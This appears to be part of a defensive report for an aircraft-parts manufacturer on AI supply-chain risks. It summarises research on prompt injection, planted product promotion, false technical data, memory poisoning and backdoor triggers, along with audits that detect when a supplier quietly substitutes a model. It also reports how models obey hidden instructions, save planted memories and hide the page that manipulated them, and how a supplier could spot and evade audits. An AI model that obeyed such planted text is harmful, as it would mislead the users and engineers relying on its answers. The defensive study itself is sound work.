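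Wang and Tian address the switch to a cheaper model. Their sealed gateway lets the customer state which supplier and model it must try first, and which failures justify a switch. For example, the manufacturer could allow a backup model only after the main one times out. After each answer, the gateway signs a record of the route and the charge. The charge is based on the supplier's token count, which the gateway cannot verify. The prototype has completed only 30 live requests.

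Both teams built their prototypes on Amazon's cloud and excluded physical attacks. Amazon can physically open the machine the router runs on, but the router's operator cannot.

Human approval is already available, but there is little evidence of how well it works against a router. A person who saw only a convincing explanation and a row of passed tests would probably have approved many of the weakened programs that Luo and colleagues produced. The approval screen should therefore show the exact command or change, and the agent should not be able to proceed without an answer. People are likely to stop reading the requests if they receive dozens a day. Having a person approve every "clear" from the inspection model would mean checking every part twice, which the manufacturer wanted to avoid. The manufacturer should save human approval for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as installing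 software or changing the rules that send a part to dispatch.

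## Limiting what rivals can plant for the AI to read

A direct contract removes the router, but the manufacturer's software still gives the model documents that outsiders wrote. A rival can exploit this without breaking in, by publishing a document and waiting for the software to find it.

Four kinds of planted text need different defences:

- Ordinary promotion praises the publisher's own product in the hope that an AI will repeat the praise. It can bias an answer, but most of it is not sabotage.
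- Hidden instructions address the model instead of the human reader, for example in white letters on a white page. This is prompt injection: the model reads the text as material but obeys it as an instruction.
- False material about a rival, such as an invented recall, looks like any other fact and contains no instruction.
- Planted memories exploit the notes that many assistants keep about their users. A document gets the assistant to save a false note, which affects later conversations after the document itself is gone.

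### Articles written for assistants

Marketers call the first kind of work generative engine optimisation, or GEO. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured one Chinese network that sells it. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO firm. Starting from the accounts that published them, they used the client names in those accounts' other articles to find more accounts. They identified 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid for, mostly promoting ordinary goods and services. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the network relied on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

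The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine assistants. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed them. The higher figure includes genuine coverage of the network's clients. When asked a second set of questions, eight assistants named the clients in 52% of their answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%.

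It is unclear how much the articles contributed to this. Assistants named a client in 59% of answers that cited a page about it and in only 15% of the others, but a popular brand would attract both pages and recommendations anyway. Clients that published more were not named more often. When the researchers asked whether a client that sold stock tips was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty, even though the network had published articles defending it.

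Planted text probably works best on obscure subjects. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes "data voids", topics on which an assistant finds too few sources to check a claim. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about a concept they had invented, and four AI search tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such success. This should worry the manufacturer, because very few web pages discuss the safe length of a crack in a particular alloy.

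### Experiments on steering recommendations

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr built web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones from makers such as Nikon. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time. When the researchers hid an instruction on the page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras. The researchers had told Copilot to look at their website, so they did not have to get Copilot to find their pages.

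They also used a page on one site to suppress other sites, by instructing Copilot to cite one invented newspaper and ignore the rest. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases Copilot's answer did not mention the page with the instruction. When several sellers attacked at once, all of them lost recommendations, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. That might be enough for a rival that only wants to stall the manufacturer's inspections.

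Newer experiments suggest that attackers don't need to plant instructions. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes one in which a seller's text for an engine hose imitated a buyer's reasoning and disparaged competing products by name. The hose rose from tenth place to first.

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs. For each request, the model received a shortlist of products and a set of documents about them. The researchers rewrote one seller's document to promote a product that was worse than the best choice or failed a strict requirement. As a control, they used a truthful document in the same ten-line format.

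The flawed product reached the top three in 3.4% to 12.7% of cases with the truthful document, depending on the model, and in 72.6% to 90.9% with the misleading ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resistant of the four models, the rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. Its first choice broke a firm requirement in 73.4% of cases, up from 23.0%.

On two of the models, the most effective document was a comparison that left out the product's drawback and added vague references to evidence. It contained no instruction to the model, but it worked better than a document that contained one.

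These results are a worst case in one respect, because the model always received the planted document. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, wrote the documents and the reference answers, though people checked a sample of the answers. The researchers did not test the strongest closed models, and choosing an office chair is a different kind of question from setting a crack limit. But the effect is large enough that the manufacturer should not assume its own model is immune without testing it.

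### Microsoft's study of planted memories

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to plant entries in assistants' memories. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

Many of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A click opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt instructed the assistant to remember a financial blog as "the go-to source" on cryptocurrency. The most aggressive prompts put whole advertisements into the assistant's memory. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, which makes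 adding such a button about as easy as installing a plug-in.

The study did not measure how often the prompts worked, and Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. A sample of links from emails also can't show how common the buttons are on the web.

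Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it makes the Copilot assistant and sells the security software it suggests using to search for these links. That is a reason to treat its broader claims cautiously, such as that the technique is "already widespread", but not to doubt that the prompts exist. Some later accounts have exaggerated the numbers. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives the number of companies as over 50 instead of 31.

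The prompts that Microsoft published promote the company that wrote them, and none attacks a competitor. But a rival of the manufacturer could use the same method. If an engineer clicked the rival's button, the assistant might remember the rival's website as the authority on crack limits.

### How often planted memories work

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often hidden text makes an AI model save a false memory about the user, which Microsoft did not measure. They tested six models by hiding text in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. In the main test, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the memory was meant to change how the model acts, such as which tools it uses, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude.

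The wording of the hidden text mattered a great deal. The researchers had used one AI to write it and another to criticise failed attempts. A simpler attack, a fake user review at the end of the document, succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases on GPT-5.5 but in 79.0% on DeepSeek V4-Pro in the main test.

The researchers then started new conversations without the document. When the user asked about a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false entry at least 90% of the time. Once retrieved, the entry influenced 42% to 85% of ordinary conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of tasks in which the model acted as an agent. On unrelated subjects, the system retrieved it at most 18% of the time. A manufacturer that tests an assistant with random questions could therefore easily miss a false memory about one alloy.

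Laboratory figures like these can exaggerate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that an earlier reported success rate of over 95% was largely due to idealised conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues partly addressed this objection by trying 25 of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. Developers may have improved both services since then.

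### A false crack limit

Suppose the manufacturer requires a second check for any crack longer than 0.3 millimetres in a certain alloy. Its software looks up each alloy's limit in the metal supplier's documents and searches the web if they don't have enough information. The rival publishes a professional-looking technical note that gives the limit as 0.8 millimetres, and a metal reseller posts the note on its website alongside other suppliers' documents.

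An inspection report then records a crack of 0.5 millimetres. The software finds the note, the model compares 0.5 with 0.8, and the part goes to dispatch. The model has read both documents correctly and followed its instructions. The rival could instead publish a false warning about a batch of metal, so that the model sends hundreds of sound parts for a second check.

### Why filters are not enough

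A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss this note, because the note contains none. Wen and colleagues tested five defences that a developer can add to the model's instructions. The figures show how often the flawed product still reached the top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of misleading document.

| Defence | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
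| Ignore instructions found in documents | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give reasons and cite the lines that support them | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Compare claims across all the documents | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Treat poorly supported claims as uncertain | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Check the evidence for and against each claim before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Truthful document, no defence | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |

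Telling the model to ignore instructions hardly helped. Having it check the evidence before ranking helped most, presumably because it then noticed documents that contradicted the seller. Even so, the flawed product did far better than it did with a truthful document. The manufacturer could ask its model to list every crack limit it finds before reaching a verdict, and send the part to a person if the limits differ. This would catch the false note if the real limit was also among the documents.

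Filters also have to be updated as attackers change their methods. In March 2026 a Chinese television programme exposed GEO firms that used ranked lists to mislead AI assistants. Tang and colleagues found that the share of ranked lists among the network's main Bilibili articles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles built around a buyer's question became more common. The network may have been avoiding detection, or its clients may have wanted something different. Either way, a filter trained on the old articles would have missed many of the new ones.

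Filters are still worth having against crude attempts. *E-GEO* (2025) found that adding a simple warning about questionable content to the model's instructions put open manipulation at a disadvantage. An automated system trying to promote products then shifted towards ordinary prose. Filters are less likely to catch a false number in a technical note, because it already reads as ordinary prose.

### Approve documents, not websites

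The manufacturer's engineers can choose the documents that set crack limits, store copies, and restrict the software to those copies. The note on the reseller's site would then never reach the model. The experiments above did not test approved lists, but the last row of the table suggests how much it could help to keep the misleading text from a model.

Approving a whole website is riskier, because outsiders can often publish there. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, Baidu's assistant took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform, where the network had many accounts. Microsoft also warns that a respectable site may have a comment section.

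The list needs an owner who adds new specifications and removes old ones, or the model will apply outdated limits. The list does not protect against an approved supplier that changes its own data sheet so that more of its metal passes. An engineer should check the most important limits in the data sheet against a published standard or the firm's own tests.

### Record where each passage came from

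The software should store each passage with its document's publisher, date and the name of its approver, and log which passages the model received for each inspection report. An engineer who later discovers the false note can then use the log to find every part whose report the model read with that note.

The model's citations are a poor substitute for this log. Copilot's answers usually didn't mention the page that had manipulated it, and asking the three models in the table to cite their evidence made two of them more likely to recommend the flawed product.

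Recording where pages come from also helps to expose false agreement. Five pages that all give 0.8 millimetres may be copies of the same note, and an answer can match its citations and still be wrong because somebody planted the cited pages. In Tang and colleagues' network, pairs of accounts that regularly shared titles across platforms typically posted the second copy 32 minutes after the first. Tang and colleagues recommend counting pages from such a group as one source, and judging the account's history as well as the text.

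### Separate reading from acting

One model can read outside documents without any power to act on them. It fills in a short form with fixed fields for the alloy, the maximum crack length and the passage that gives that length. Ordinary software rejects any other output and applies the limit to the inspection report. If a document contains a hidden instruction to clear the part, the model can't pass it on in the crack-length field, which accepts only a number.

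The false limit of 0.8 millimetres would still fit the form, so the software should also reject any limit above the one the engineers have approved. If the manufacturer has an approved limit for every alloy, the model doesn't need to look for limits in outside documents.

The reading model should have no access to email, dispatch commands or long-term memory. This limits the damage if a planted instruction takes control of the model, but none of the studies above measured how much the separation helps.

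### Inspect the assistant's memory

The inspection model judges each part separately, so the manufacturer can turn off its long-term memory. Engineers who want to keep memory on in their general assistants should read the saved entries regularly, delete any they don't recognise, and avoid links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft also advises security staff to search email and chat for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", though that search would miss a memory planted by a document.

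Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that tell the model not to save memories from outside documents. A simple version reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 only from 99.8% to 94.6%. An automatically refined version reduced it to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to this defence succeeded 15.2% of the time. On Kimi-K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, adapting the attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. The researchers did not test whether people spot false entries, which can look like ordinary preferences.

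Marking outside text as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to save anything from it, worked better on GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 4.6% of cases, or 4.8% after the attack was adapted. With the same defence, the attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The manufacturer therefore has to test a defence on the model it uses, and test it again when that model changes.

### Compare answers with and without a source

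The manufacturer can also run the same inspection report through the model twice, once with a document, such as a technical note, and once without it. If the model answers "check again" without the note and "clear" with it, someone should read the note before the part leaves the factory. The engineer can use such changes to decide which of several documents to read first, but a change doesn't prove sabotage, because useful documents are also supposed to affect answers.

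Chance can also change the answer on a borderline report, so the manufacturer should run each version a few times. If the false note appears twice, removing one copy makes no difference because the other still gives the same limit. The software should therefore remove all passages from the same origin together, which it can do only if it has recorded each passage's origin.

For simple facts, the software can also ask the model to read each source separately, then take the answer that most independent sources support. Nestaas and colleagues thought this method promising for factual questions but doubted that it would work for choosing between competing products. A crack limit is a simple fact, but if only one independent source gives the limit for a rare alloy, the software has no other answers to compare it with.

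With five sources, removing each one once takes six runs per report, including the run with all five. The manufacturer could do fewer runs by testing only when the report records a crack and the model answers "clear", because that combination could put a cracked bracket on an aircraft.

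## Testing whether the served model has changed

The aircraft-parts manufacturer can test from outside whether the supplier has quietly replaced the model. An identity test checks whether the endpoint is serving the advertised model by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. A change test checks whether the model is still the one the manufacturer tested last month, and requires only the manufacturer's own record of earlier answers. A change test works even if the weights are secret, but it can't reveal tampering that happened before the record began.

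An unchanged model's answers vary by chance, so both kinds of test make mistakes. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an unchanged model, and its power is how often it flags a changed one. The manufacturer needs both figures, because a test that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every change.

### Simple checks that fail

The easiest identity test is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that models usually gave only a family name and a developer, and gave reliable answers to questions about technical details such as size less than 5% of the time. A supplier can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name.

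Public benchmarks are poor at detecting quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' writing apart were right about half the time, no better than chance. The 8-bit version may be just as good for general knowledge, but the benchmarks did not cover specialised tasks such as checking brackets for cracks.

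A supplier can also substitute only some of the answers. If it sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that 20 random answers include none from that model is:

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

An expert who could recognise every substituted answer would therefore still miss the substitution about one time in eight. With 50 answers, the chance of missing it falls to 0.5%. Practical tests need more than 50 answers because most substituted answers look normal.

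### Measuring how surprising an answer is

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, is an identity test for partial substitution. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, so the test works only for open models. The tester sends the endpoint a few hundred ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and uses their own copy of the model to calculate how likely each answer was.

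1. For each token in an answer, the tester's copy gives a probability p. The token's surprisal is s = −ln p, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.
2. Some positions are hard to predict even for the model that wrote the text. The tester therefore calculates the surprisal that the model's own choices would produce on average at each position, H, and the variance around that average, σ².
3. The tester adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides by the expected spread:

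   z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

4. The tester repeats this at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the z scores of all the answers add up to as near zero as possible.
5. At that temperature, the tester counts the answers with z above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold, it flags the endpoint.

Suppose an answer has 20 positions at which the model gives one word a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. The likely word has a surprisal of 0.11 and the unlikely one 2.30, so H is 0.33 and σ² is 0.4345. A typical answer uses the unlikely word twice, which gives a z of 0. An answer that uses it seven times has a total surprisal 11.0 above the expected value. Dividing this by √(20 × 0.4345), or 2.95, gives a z of 3.7, so the answer would count as atypical.

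Step 4 allows for legitimate differences in suppliers' settings, such as temperature, repetition penalties and default instructions. These tend to shift all the answers together, and the fitted temperature accounts for much of the shift. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that look odd at any temperature. When the researchers left out this step, the test's power fell to zero in three of their four main comparisons.

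To set the threshold, they ran their own copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated many honest audits of each. For every configuration, they found the count that 95% of audits did not exceed, then used the highest of these counts. With 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

### What the test caught and missed

The researchers tested this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with answers of up to 30 tokens and up to 400 tokens. They collected answers from 26 endpoints that they judged honest based on the suppliers' descriptions and a short check of the settings. The highest false-alarm rate among them was 6.9%.

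To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from their own copy of the advertised one. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in charges, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The results varied widely with the substitute:

| Advertised model and answer length | Substitute for 10% of answers | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
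|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, short | A cheaper Gemma | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen, long | The previous Qwen, from another supplier | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen, short | The previous Qwen, from another supplier | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | The previous Qwen, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

The power of zero in the last row rose to only 7% when the researchers substituted a quarter of the answers. This gap matters because a developer that wanted to save money on its newest model would already have the previous one available to substitute.

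The test also rarely flags some heavily compressed models. Three endpoints served Qwen with 4-bit weights, and the test flagged them in at most 0.3% of audits. A manufacturer that has paid for the uncompressed model would need another test to detect such compression.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a simpler comparison. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy. It then takes pairs of answers and counts the positions at which their tokens match. If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set:

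distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance between the sets each time, to see how large it gets by chance. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test's median chance of detecting compressed models and models with a hidden statistical watermark was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from Meta's originals, at less than $1 per audit. Some of those endpoints were further from Meta's original than a completely different model would have been. The test can also detect changes over time by comparing an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones.

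The test is much weaker when only some answers come from a substitute model. In the experiments in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, its detection rate fell to about 5% when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers. The false-alarm rate was also 5%, so the test was no better than chance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer per prompt from the endpoint with 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words tend to come, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so endpoint answers that keep ranking near one end indicate that something differs.

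This test did better than Gao and colleagues' method in most comparisons. Its power to detect a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, was 39%, compared with 21% for Gao and colleagues' method. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral, but the rank test was less sensitive to trivial differences. One supplier's service dropped the space at the start of each answer, and Gao and colleagues' method flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the method flagged the service 21% of the time.

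With 200 requests and 10% substitution, *API-TAIL* reports a power of zero for both older tests on short answers. The researchers adapted these tests and set their thresholds to tolerate the same wide range of honest configurations as their own test. This is a fair comparison for a customer that doesn't mind how the supplier runs the model. A customer whose contract specifies the exact version and settings could use a narrower range, which would give the older tests more power.

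### When the weights are secret

The manufacturer may well use a closed model, in which case it can't run tests that need the weights, but it can still compare a router with the developer's own endpoint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five simple multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a number at random. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models.

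Suppose the official endpoint picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the router picks it in 15 of 50. If both served the same model, the best estimate of its preference for 7 would be 615 in 1,050, so the router should have picked 7 about 29 times. The tester measures the mismatch by adding up the following over both endpoints and both outcomes, "7" and "anything else":

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

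Here χ² is 17.7. A mismatch at least this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 38,000 tests of identical models.

The tester then combines the probabilities from the five questions, using a formula that gives the most weight to very small ones. If one question produces a probability of 0.0001 and the other four an unremarkable 0.5, the combined figure is 0.0005, whereas a simple average would be about 0.4 and would hide the low result.

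Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each for the others in turn. For the four they studied in detail, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the router used one model throughout. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for these four, after a one-time collection of 5,000 official answers that cost less than a dollar. They used simulations to estimate how well the method measures partial substitution.

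This test uses the developer's own endpoint as the trusted copy, so it can show that a router's model differs from the developer's, but not that the developer serves the model it advertises. Where two companies sell the same closed model, the manufacturer could detect a difference by comparing them, but could not tell from that alone which company was serving the advertised model.

An agent's tool calls may identify the underlying model better than the wording of its answers, because instructions added by suppliers change the wording more. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tools a model calls in a given situation. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it covered. It could suit the manufacturer's coding agents, but not an inspection model that calls no tools.

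### Watching for change one token at a time

Change tests can be extremely cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some endpoints return not only the token but also the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates, which carry far more information than the token itself. The tester averages each candidate's figure over a batch of requests, does the same for a later batch, and calculates:

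S = average over all candidates of |earlier mean − later mean|

Rounding makes these figures fluctuate too, so the tester shuffles the two batches to see how large S gets by chance.

This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes all the weights a little, so even a prompt unrelated to the new training can reveal it. On a set of 290 altered models, the method scored 0.92 and Gao and colleagues' method scored 0.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older method. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

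One study monitored 189 endpoints for over four months, counting only jumps far outside each endpoint's normal variation. It found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis later saw dozens of configuration identifiers behind single OpenAI model names. One plausible explanation is that most of those configuration changes hardly affected the answers, though the two studies covered different periods.

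When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for probabilities by looking for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, and no other token is close, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is:

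p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

In a tie, d is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights moves d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the model almost never picks the other token. On a prompt with a clear favourite, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature.

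The tester finds these border prompts by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It then records 50 answers to each of five border prompts, and later collects three new answers to each. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two answers will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. It would happen on all five prompts by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

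Hourly tests of this kind would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, the method scored 0.90 on the same scale as before, and the best text-only alternative scored 0.61. Chauvin and colleagues found border prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. The method is difficult to use on a model that writes hidden reasoning before its answer, because the customer can't see the first token.

Researchers who monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days found eight lasting changes. In one case, the supplier Together AI was sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one, a change it had announced in its public change log.

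| Test | What the customer needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 in charges per audit | Some close relatives of the advertised model; compression |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers | Under $1 per audit | Partial substitution; trivial formatting differences |
| Zhu and colleagues | The advertised model's weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per audit | 8-bit compression |
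| Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | Up to $0.05 per audit for four models | A router may recognise the questions |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Most endpoints don't return them |
| Border prompts | Text at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | No usable prompts on about a fifth of endpoints |

### Twenty-six false alarms a year

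Frequent testing produces frequent false alarms. If the manufacturer uses ten endpoints across its business and tests each one weekly with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it should expect:

10 × 52 × 0.05 = 26 false alarms a year

If one endpoint does change that year, its alarm will be one of about 27, and staff who have already investigated a dozen false alarms may ignore it.

The manufacturer could run the test again after each alarm and act only if it fails twice. If the errors are independent, this reduces the false alarms to 1.3 a year. Repeating the test also reduces power, because a test that catches a change 69% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 48% of the time. The manufacturer can recover some power by making the second test larger, which adds few queries overall because the second test runs only after an alarm. Repetition doesn't help if an endpoint serving the correct model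 has some harmless peculiarity that sets off the test every time.

### How a supplier could recognise a test

All of these tests can fail if a dishonest supplier identifies the test requests and sends only those to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how a supplier could match prompts against known benchmark questions, including reworded ones, or look for repeated prompts. A supplier could also look for requests that ordinary customers rarely make, such as sending the letter "x" every hour or asking for a random number 50 times, and for unusual settings, such as a limit of one token.

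A supplier can also withhold what a test needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. This made one-token tests impossible there, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did it to obstruct testing.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by using prompts from real conversations and sending each only once. They have not tested the method against a supplier that knows how it works. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a supplier caught hiding changes from testers would suffer more than one that merely failed to announce an update. This is plausible for a company that cuts its own costs by changing what it serves to thousands of customers, any of whom might find out. The argument is weaker for a bribed employee who alters one customer's answers, because almost nobody but that customer could notice.

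The manufacturer should therefore run its own tests from the account that handles its real reports, with the same software and settings and at the same hours. This makes the tests harder for the supplier to single out. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software test is reliable against a determined supplier, and regards hardware attestation as the most robust alternative.

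### A change is not proof of intent

Innocent causes can also trigger these tests. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the endpoint's supplier openly says that it adds its own instructions. Miao and colleagues found that a difference in settings alone could make their test reject the right model. Log-probability tracking reacts to new chips or server software as well as to new weights.

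Even when the cause of a change is confirmed, the motive may remain unclear. In 2025, altered standing instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. According to Chauvin and colleagues, two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Testing Grok's answers could have detected all three changes, but not whether a rogue employee or a bad update was responsible.

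A change isn't necessarily harmful either, since the new version may read inspection reports better than the old one. The manufacturer therefore needs a test of how well the model does its work, and only the manufacturer's own engineers can build one.

### A private set of inspection reports

The manufacturer should collect inspection reports for which it knows the right answer, because engineers have measured the parts or cut them open. Most of the reports should describe cracked parts, since wrongly clearing one is the worst mistake. Some should describe sound parts, to catch a model that flags too many of them. The set should cover every production line, alloy and metal supplier, and include borderline cracks as well as obvious ones.

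Random prompts are no substitute for such a set. Suppose a backdoor has a trigger that appears in one random prompt per million. The chance that 10,000 random prompts include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The manufacturer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger. But if the trigger is a phrase that one metal supplier uses in its reports, a few of that supplier's real reports will contain it. Real reports still can't expose a trigger that the attacker is saving for later, such as a part number that doesn't exist yet.

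The reports have to stay off the public web and out of the firm's fine-tuning data, or a model may learn the answers. The supplier sees each report during a test but never needs to see the right answer. Since repeated reports are easy to recognise, the manufacturer should retire each one after a few uses. It can make new ones by changing details such as the part number or the position of the crack, provided an engineer confirms that the answer is still correct.

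Suppose the manufacturer sends 200 reports on cracked parts each month, and its model normally clears 2% of them by mistake, or about four. If the manufacturer investigates whenever it finds ten or more mistakes, an unchanged model will trigger an investigation in about 0.7% of months. If the error rate rises to 8%, the manufacturer has a 96% chance of noticing in the first month.

A narrow attack could stay below that limit. If five of the 200 reports come from one production line and a rival has made the model clear everything from that line, the total number of mistakes rises only to about nine. The manufacturer should therefore also count mistakes by production line, alloy and metal supplier. An unchanged model with a 2% error rate would clear all five cracked parts from one line about three times in a billion, unless those reports were unusually hard to classify.

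### A testing schedule

The manufacturer can mix the 200 test reports in with the real ones over the month, about ten each working day. Its software must keep a separate list of the test reports so that no verdict on them can release an actual part. It should send each test report with the same stored reference documents every time, because a new data sheet could change an answer and look like a change in the model.

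| When | What to do | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Before accepting a model | Run the whole private set several times; save the answers, settings and documents; find border prompts or record probabilities | More mistakes than the engineers agreed to accept |
| Every hour | Run a one-token change test, if the endpoint allows it | A shift that lasts a full day |
| Every working day | Send about ten private reports among the real ones | Any large, obvious crack that the model clears |
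| Every week | Run an identity test, if the model is open or reaches the factory through a router | Two failures in a row |
| Every month | Count the mistakes, in total and by group | Ten mistakes in 200, or a cluster in one group |
| After an alarm or an announced update | Run a reserve set that the supplier has never seen | Clearly more mistakes than at acceptance |
| Twice a year | Secretly send the test reports to a weaker model | No alarm |

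The hourly test is a cheap way to decide when to look harder, so if its results shift, the manufacturer should run the reserve set before accusing anyone. If the reserve set shows no loss of quality, the manufacturer can save the new answers as its baseline. It should keep the old baseline too, because a saboteur could make a series of small changes, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. Comparing each month's results with those from the original acceptance test would reveal the total drift.

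The twice-yearly exercise measures how well the manufacturer can detect a change in the model. An engineer sends the test reports to a cheaper model without telling the staff who monitor the results, then records how long they take to raise the alarm. The engineer can also change the model's instructions so that it clears parts from one production line. If nobody notices within a month, the manufacturer needs more test reports from that line or a lower threshold for investigating it.

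## Preparing for a supplier that alters or withdraws the service

If tests show that the aircraft-parts manufacturer's model has changed, the supplier may have been within its rights to change it. Contracts for hosted AI commonly allow the supplier to revise the model, limit a customer's usage, suspend an account or end the service. None of this is sabotage if done openly and in good faith, but the manufacturer still loses the model it tested. The customer is in a worse position when the supplier is also a competitor, because the supplier then gains from the customer's trouble and may be able to cause it without breaking any rule.

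### Retired models

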